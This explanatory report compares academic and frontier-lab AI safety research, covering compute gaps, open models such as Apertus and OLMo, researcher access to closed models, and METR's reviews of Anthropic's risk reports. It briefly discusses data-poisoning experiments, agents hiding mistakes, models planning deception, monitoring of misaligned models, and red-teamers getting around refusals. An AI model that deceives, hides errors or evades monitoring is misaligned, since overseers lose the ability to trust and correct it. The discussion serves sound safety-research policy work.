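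Hernández-Cano and colleagues tested memorization by planting passages from out-of-copyright books in the training data and repeating them between 1 and 128 times. The models could not recite the passages reliably even after 128 repetitions, and their scores on other tasks barely fell. But the team did only one training run at 70 billion parameters, so the comparison with ordinary training has to come from smaller models. A model that can't repeat a passage exactly might also reveal a private fact in other words.

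Other studies use released models to find out which stage of training produced a behaviour. After pre-training, developers usually fine-tune a model on example conversations and then on pairs of better and worse answers. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), a study of how models respond to different varieties of a language, compares versions saved after each of these steps. It uses six OLMo models, from 1 to 32 billion parameters, and several from other families. A safety researcher could use the same versions to check whether a particular step made a model more likely to flatter its users.

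### How far these models are from the frontier

The table compares the final training runs. The last column assumes that the GPUs ran at a third of their top speed. For Apertus, the 6ND formula gives a similar figure, 6.3. The GPT-4 row is an outside estimate from *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025).

| Model | Parameters (billions) | GPU-hours | Chip | Operations (trillion trillion) |
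|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM, 2022 | 176 | 1.08 million | A100 | 0.4 |
| Pythia 12B, 2023 | 12 | 72,300 | A100 | 0.03 |
| GPT-4, 2023 | Undisclosed | 57 million | A100 | 21 |
| Apertus 70B, 2025 | 70 | 6 million | Grace Hopper | 7 |
| Olmo 3 32B, 2025 | 32 | 1.4 million | H100 | 1.7 |

Apertus used far more compute than BLOOM, but only about a third of what OpenAI had used for GPT-4 two and a half years earlier. Companies seldom publish such figures for their newest models, but if the compute used to train the leading model has doubled just once a year since GPT-4, it would now be around forty times what Apertus used.

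Schlag, of the Swiss team behind Apertus, told CSCS (2026) that the model is "not about competing with frontier models from private companies". Ibrahim (2026), in *Swiss AI model Apertus one year on*, reports that Apertus was downloaded four million times in its first year but has weaknesses on key tasks that limit its competitiveness. Ai2 says that the base version of Olmo 3 32B beats every other fully open base model, a comparison that excludes closed models and open-weight models such as Kimi K3.

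The gap matters most for research on AI agents. Apertus 1.5 can reason at length before it answers, but according to its model card, it can't use tools while doing so. Researchers studying whether an agent will hide a mistake during a long task need a model that can attempt the task.

### Whether findings on small models hold for larger ones

Some findings do carry over as models grow. Apertus's developers tested their changes to the architecture and training method on models with 1.5 billion parameters, then combined them in a 3-billion-parameter model. The combined model matched a standard design with 30–40% fewer training tokens. The team also repeated the early training of two OLMo 2 models on the same text. Their method needed 46% fewer tokens than the originals at 1 billion parameters and 30% fewer at 7 billion.

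BigScience found that small models trained only on filtered web pages did worse than those trained on books, academic papers and code as well. It also cited a 13-billion-parameter model trained on web pages, which scored below an OpenAI model that the team believed to be half the size. This comparison is much weaker evidence than the one with OLMo 2, because the OpenAI model could have differed in many ways besides its data.

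Some evidence also suggests that size can change the result. Near the end of training, developers gradually reduce how much each step changes the weights, and the model usually improves faster when they do. The smaller Apertus model did, but the 70-billion-parameter one showed no clear change. Hernández-Cano and colleagues suspect that they had made the steps too small throughout the run. If so, the cause was a poor setting rather than size itself, but they had not seen the problem in small models and had no time in their schedule to try other values at full scale.

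BigScience had a similar problem with an extra operation meant to keep training stable. The operation lowered the average score of a 1.3-billion-parameter model from 43.5% to 42.2%, which was a reason to leave it out. But it made trial runs with 104 billion parameters much more stable, and the team included it in BLOOM. Researchers later blamed much of the instability on the number format used in those trials, so BLOOM may not have needed the operation.

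Models can also change internally as they grow. Le Scao and colleagues cite a finding that models with more than about 6.7 billion parameters develop outlier features in their activations. They admit that this casts doubt on whether tests at 1.3 billion parameters apply to a model of BLOOM's size, which is a particular concern for interpretability research.

Most of this evidence concerns how efficiently models learn, which tends to change smoothly with size, but safety researchers often study behaviour that requires a certain level of ability. They can't use a model too weak to plan ahead to find out whether its training would lead it to plan a deception, even if they have many of its checkpoints. The training methods that Chen and colleagues tested still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, but the gap between academic and frontier models may be far wider than that.

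Comparing models of different sizes shows the effect of size if nothing else differs between them. The Pythia models meet this condition, but the two Apertus models were trained on different sequences of data, so a behaviour that appears only in the larger one could come from either its size or its training data. Even if a trend holds from 1 to 70 billion parameters, someone with access to frontier models would have to test whether it extends to them.

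### One run for many groups

Many groups can use a fully open model for the cost of one training run, because its files can be copied. They can also learn from the experiments that came before the final run. Ai2 estimates that in some cases 82% of the effort of training a model goes into this exploratory work. If a company keeps that work secret, other teams have to repeat it.

Sharing also concentrates research on a few models. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that 1% of the models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them, account for 99% of downloads. The brain-activity study used an OLMo 2 model because its authors knew of no better model under 10 billion parameters with enough checkpoints. Any peculiarity in that model could affect many papers.

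Researchers can reduce this risk by using several families of models. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses Pythia, OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and a set of GPT-2 models that Stanford researchers retrained from different random starting points. These families differ in both internal design and training data, so a pattern that appears in all of them is less likely to come from a peculiarity of one. But no other family has Apertus's combination of size, languages and training method.

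The original developers' choices also limit what later groups can study. Apertus's team removed text from websites whose owners had since opted out of AI training, which reduced its English data by about 8%. For nine languages, it also removed from some of its sources the 5% of web documents that a classifier rated most toxic. Researchers who want to know how that text would have changed the model need another training run. They can continue training from a checkpoint on new data, as Tice and colleagues did in *Alignment Pretraining*, but they can't undo what the model has already learned or easily change its architecture.

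Outsiders usually have little say in these decisions. Linåker and colleagues interviewed 17 developers from 14 open-model projects and found that they collaborate selectively early on and much more broadly after release. BigScience was an exception, since three volunteers were enough to add a language before training began.

The operator of a public machine could give safety researchers a similar opportunity by inviting proposals before a large run. Apertus's developers planted their book passages this way, as well as some examples for research on data poisoning, in which an attacker adds text to the training data to change a model's behaviour. The planted material accounted for at most about 5 billion of the 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 2,000 of the 6 million GPU-hours. A group that thought of the same experiment after the run would have to train a new model.

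## Studying closed frontier models on the companies' terms

However many GPU-hours academics have, they can see the internals, training records and unreleased versions of closed models only if the company agrees.

Researchers who lack records of how a model was trained can base their explanations of its behaviour on false assumptions. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) describes a researcher who published hypotheses about why a model behaved as it did, assuming that the developer had used reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's judgements of its answers. Credible sources later told the researcher that the developer hadn't used it, so the hypotheses no longer applied.

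Unreleased models are even harder to study. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers Model 2, a system the company had not released, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). If a dangerous behaviour first appears in a model like this, academics can't investigate it until the company releases the model or gives them access.

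### Projects that academics gave up

For a report published by GovAI, Bucknall and Trager interviewed 12 AI researchers. Seven, all mainly academics, said access to a suitable model could decide whether a project went ahead. One said their lab had "just settled on other projects to avoid the limitations". This is unusually direct evidence that access changes research agendas, although it comes from only a few people.

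More compute would have helped in some of these cases. One researcher wanted to study how fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour, but the largest open-weight models were too expensive and complicated to fine-tune. Other projects needed abilities that only the best closed models had. For example, GPT-4 could easily keep track of which words "x" and "y" stood for, but open models with about 20 billion parameters struggled. The researcher saw little point in looking for the mechanism behind a skill these models barely had. Open-weight models have since improved enough for Prakash and colleagues to study a similar skill in Llama 3 70B, but newer abilities may raise the same problem.

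Bucknall and Trager also checked how researchers obtained the models used in 66 safety papers. "Internal" means the researchers or their organisation built the model.

| Research team | Internal | Paid or free interface | Open model | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 26 | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| Company and university | 4 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| University | 1 | 5 | 10 | 2 |
| Independent | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

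None of the 25 interpretability papers relied on an interface alone. The sample overstates the companies' share of safety research because it started with papers from five AI companies and labs and added papers that cited them. The contrast between the rows is more reliable, though it dates from April 2023.

### Who decides what outsiders can study

The table compares the main ways for outsiders to study a closed model. Terms vary between companies, especially for fellowships and joint papers.

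| Route | Who chooses the question | What the outsider sees | Who can block publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid interface | The researcher, within the company's usage rules | Answers, and sometimes token probabilities or a fine-tuning service | Nobody directly, but the company can close the account |
| Researcher credits | The researcher proposes and the company selects | Usually the same as a paying customer | Nobody directly, but the company can refuse more credits |
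| Fellowship or joint paper | The researcher and company staff | Sometimes internals or checkpoints | The company, if the agreement lets it |
| Negotiated review | The company and the evaluator | Confidential documents and sometimes staff | The company, if it has a veto |
| Evaluators inside the company | The evaluator, within an agreed scope | Much of what an employee sees | The company can remove confidential details |

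Paying customers have the most freedom to publish but see the least of the model. Even for them, companies' terms of service forbid much of what safety researchers do, such as trying to get around a model's refusals. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) argues that this pushes researchers towards milder tests on less important risks. Cost is another limit. A PhD student told Bucknall and Trager that experiments became expensive when they had to be statistically reliable.

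Credits reduce the cost but give the company a say in who does the research, as with the credits that companies donate to NAIRR. According to Longpre and colleagues, company programmes often don't tell applicants they were rejected, and researchers have a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helps. These observations come from informal discussions among people who had done this kind of testing, so they leave out anyone the rules had deterred entirely and could understate the problem.

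Fellowships and joint papers can provide much deeper access. Chen and colleagues' team, which included Anthropic fellows, was able to run an experiment on an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8. But to get this kind of access, an outsider has to find a question that someone at the company also wants to answer, so a study of whether the company had misled the public would be difficult to arrange.

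In a negotiated review, a company shows confidential evidence to an evaluator, who then publishes a judgement. METR, an American non-profit evaluation group, has done several of these reviews. A university professor with a large compute allocation has no claim to the same access.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In its August 2026 report, Anthropic concluded that the risk of a misaligned model causing a catastrophe was low as of July. It argued that its models probably couldn't carry out a harmful plan without staff noticing, and that they were very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that affected their behaviour in all situations. If a model was misaligned only in certain situations, Anthropic argued, monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent the worst harm.

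Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They based their review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they judged the company's evidence and collected none of their own. They call the review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part, but made no redactions. METR made minor changes after feedback from Anthropic and kept all its conclusions.

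METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The low estimate may therefore not hold for the next model, which could be more capable without being better aligned.

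The public version of Anthropic's report left out some examples that made METR think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Without METR's review, readers would probably have overestimated the monitoring. They still can't examine the missing examples, so they have to trust METR's interpretation.

Anthropic's veto evidently didn't stop METR from being critical. METR had already published a critical review of an earlier risk report. In a May review of Anthropic's case about automated research, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version. But Anthropic allowed these reviews to be published, and outsiders might never hear of one that a company had vetoed. An evaluator who wants to be invited back also has a reason to be polite.

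METR's review was also limited to whether Anthropic's argument supported its conclusion, a narrower question than many academics would ask. An interpretability researcher might want to know what happens inside the model when it misbehaves, which no one can determine from documents without experiments on the model.

### Deeper access and more redactions

Anthropic has shown METR more over time. It shared redacted and unredacted drafts of its report for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). For a March 2026 review of its report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic shared five passages missing from the public version and answered more than two dozen questions, according to METR (2026).

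The biggest change came in October 2026, when Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for a METR team in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto their findings. METR's review of the misalignment section came out five days after the announcement, but METR had agreed to do it under the older terms.

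Anthropic can still remove confidential information under the new arrangement, but METR can disclose that Anthropic has done so. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to withhold "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

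METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers who want to check that judgement don't have access to much of the evidence behind it.

Anthropic had a veto over METR's October review but not its November one, yet METR published the October review without redactions and lost most of its best evidence to redactions in November. This is probably because METR saw many more secrets the second time. Deeper access should make an evaluator's judgement more accurate, but it can also make that judgement harder for others to reproduce.

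Outside assessments of AI companies can be published without heavy redaction. In early 2026, METR ran a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where it notes otherwise, the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions.

Anthropic wants its evaluators to hold no shares in the company. It is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and has begun talks with others, including Hugging Face. None of the organizations it names is a university. Evaluators who are financially independent of Anthropic can still depend on it for all the access they get.

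### When a company withdraws a model

In March 2023, OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would end support for Codex, its code-writing model. AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models* reports finding 96 computer science preprints with "Codex" in their abstracts. Without the model, nobody could repeat experiments that had used it. If a newer model gave a different result, a critic couldn't tell whether the original paper was wrong or the models simply differed.

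The figure of 96 is a rough count of the affected studies. The search missed unfinished work and papers that used Codex without naming it in the abstract, and it may have included some that mentioned Codex without using it. AI Snake Oil also refers to "hundreds" of papers, which the search doesn't support. *The benefits of open-source AI* (Blankvoort, 2026) puts the number at nearly a hundred.

An OpenAI spokesman replied that Codex had always been a free, limited trial and was different from the company's "actual widely available models", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead*. After complaints, OpenAI said researchers could apply to keep using it for a limited time, but did not say how long or who would qualify. OpenAI's *Outage on code-davinci-002* (2023) records a 15-minute fault in one of the Codex models that June, so someone was still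 using it after the deadline, but a group planning a replication could hardly have relied on continued access.

At the time, OpenAI kept fixed versions of its newer models for only three months, often less time than a journal takes to review a paper. Companies have since made some longer commitments. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. It could therefore bring back an old model for a replication, but the promise doesn't entitle researchers to use one.

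### Proposals for graded access

Bucknall and Trager proposed that companies build "research APIs", a form of structured access that would give trusted researchers more access than ordinary customers have, but only as much as each project needed. As on NDIF, a researcher could train a probe or switch off part of a model, and the company's server would return only the results.

Bucknall and Trager's main recommendations were more modest. They asked for stable model versions, token probabilities, a choice of methods for picking each token, fine-tuning, information about training, and sets of related models that differ in one respect, such as size. Interpretability researchers would still have lacked the activations they need. Bucknall and Trager thought access to internals could become essential if interpretability methods matured.

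European policy has since moved in this direction, mainly for safety evaluations. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access and suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. The evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 had one week. The code doesn't define appropriate access, so Charnock and colleagues proposed three levels:

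| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | Matching standard in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Answers only | Minimal | "Best practice" |
| 2 | Some internals and fine-tuning | Substantial | "The state of the art" |
| 3 | Full activations and custom training | Comprehensive | "More innovative" |

On this reading, a company could meet the code's "best practice" standard without showing an evaluator any of the model's internals. Charnock and colleagues suggest the first level for minor updates and the third for models with a sudden jump in capabilities.

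According to Anthropic, the American companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence have also pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. But academics with their own questions can easily fall outside such arrangements. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from a British security think tank, distinguishes access for governments, independent evaluators and cybersecurity researchers. A university group studying how a model represents deception doesn't fit any of these categories well.

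A government could bargain on academics' behalf, as NSF did when it paid for instruments on private telescopes in return for observing nights open to outside astronomers. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) recommended that policymakers create a programme in which an independent body would manage researchers' access. The companies would no longer choose the researchers, but they would still have to supply the models.

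### Legal protection for good-faith testing

Longpre and colleagues were more concerned that researchers with ordinary access could lose it. They knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended the account of one artist who showed that its image generator imitated existing works, and gave him no warning or explanation. Repeated suspensions without refunds can cost a researcher hundreds of dollars.

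Longpre and colleagues asked companies for two promises. Under a legal "safe harbor", a company wouldn't sue people who tested its models in good faith and followed its rules for reporting flaws. Those rules usually require keeping a flaw confidential for up to 90 days. Under a technical safe harbor, the company would try not to penalise these people's accounts, and would offer a transparent appeal if it did. The company alone shouldn't decide what counts as good faith, since it could then exclude its critics.

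They also suggested that universities or NAIRR could approve researchers and take responsibility for any misuse. The University of Michigan had played a similar role for research on Meta's social media data. The scheme would work less well if companies accepted only a few friendly partners.

After seeing a draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its existing legal protection to "academic model safety research", though Longpre and colleagues still found the scope ambiguous. Governments have done less. The US Department of Justice announced in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge good-faith security researchers, but that policy doesn't stop companies from suing researchers or closing their accounts. Researchers also sought an exemption from copyright law to investigate bias in AI systems, but the US Copyright Office recommended against it in October 2024.

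### Why companies refuse

Companies worry that deeper access would help someone steal a model. A user who sees token probabilities can work out some details of the model's design, and a user who also sees activations and gradients (the calculated effects of small changes to the weights) might be able to reconstruct parts of the model. Charnock and colleagues reply that companies can keep the weights on their own servers, log what users do, close accounts automatically and require the most sensitive work to be done on site.

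Misuse is a separate concern. Evaluators sometimes test a version of a model that has not been trained to refuse harmful requests, and a malicious evaluator could use it to plan a cyberattack. Careful vetting and delayed disclosure reduce this risk, but they take staff time, and vetting may favour established groups. RUSI (2026) held workshops on these security problems and included both independent researchers and evaluation companies. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) treats how to balance useful access with protection against theft and misuse as an unsolved research problem.

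Trade secrets are harder to protect by technical means, because sometimes the finding is the secret. A secure server could not have kept rivals from reading evidence about Anthropic's research methods if METR had published it. Evaluators can see such evidence under confidentiality agreements, but academics who sign one may lose the freedom to publish the results they most want others to check.

Companies have less reason to withhold an unchanging version of a model they already sell, or a promise not to punish good-faith testing, because neither reveals how they trained the model or requires them to show outsiders the weights. Keeping old models available does take up processors, and lenient rules could shelter some bad actors.

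Access also affects which tools outsiders can use for research. *Model access for third-parties* argues that the gap between the models available to employees and those available to outsiders may grow, and that outside safety groups should get the same models as employees so they can use AI agents for safety work. If companies keep their best agents for themselves, academics with plenty of GPU-hours could still fall behind in the research that agents do well.
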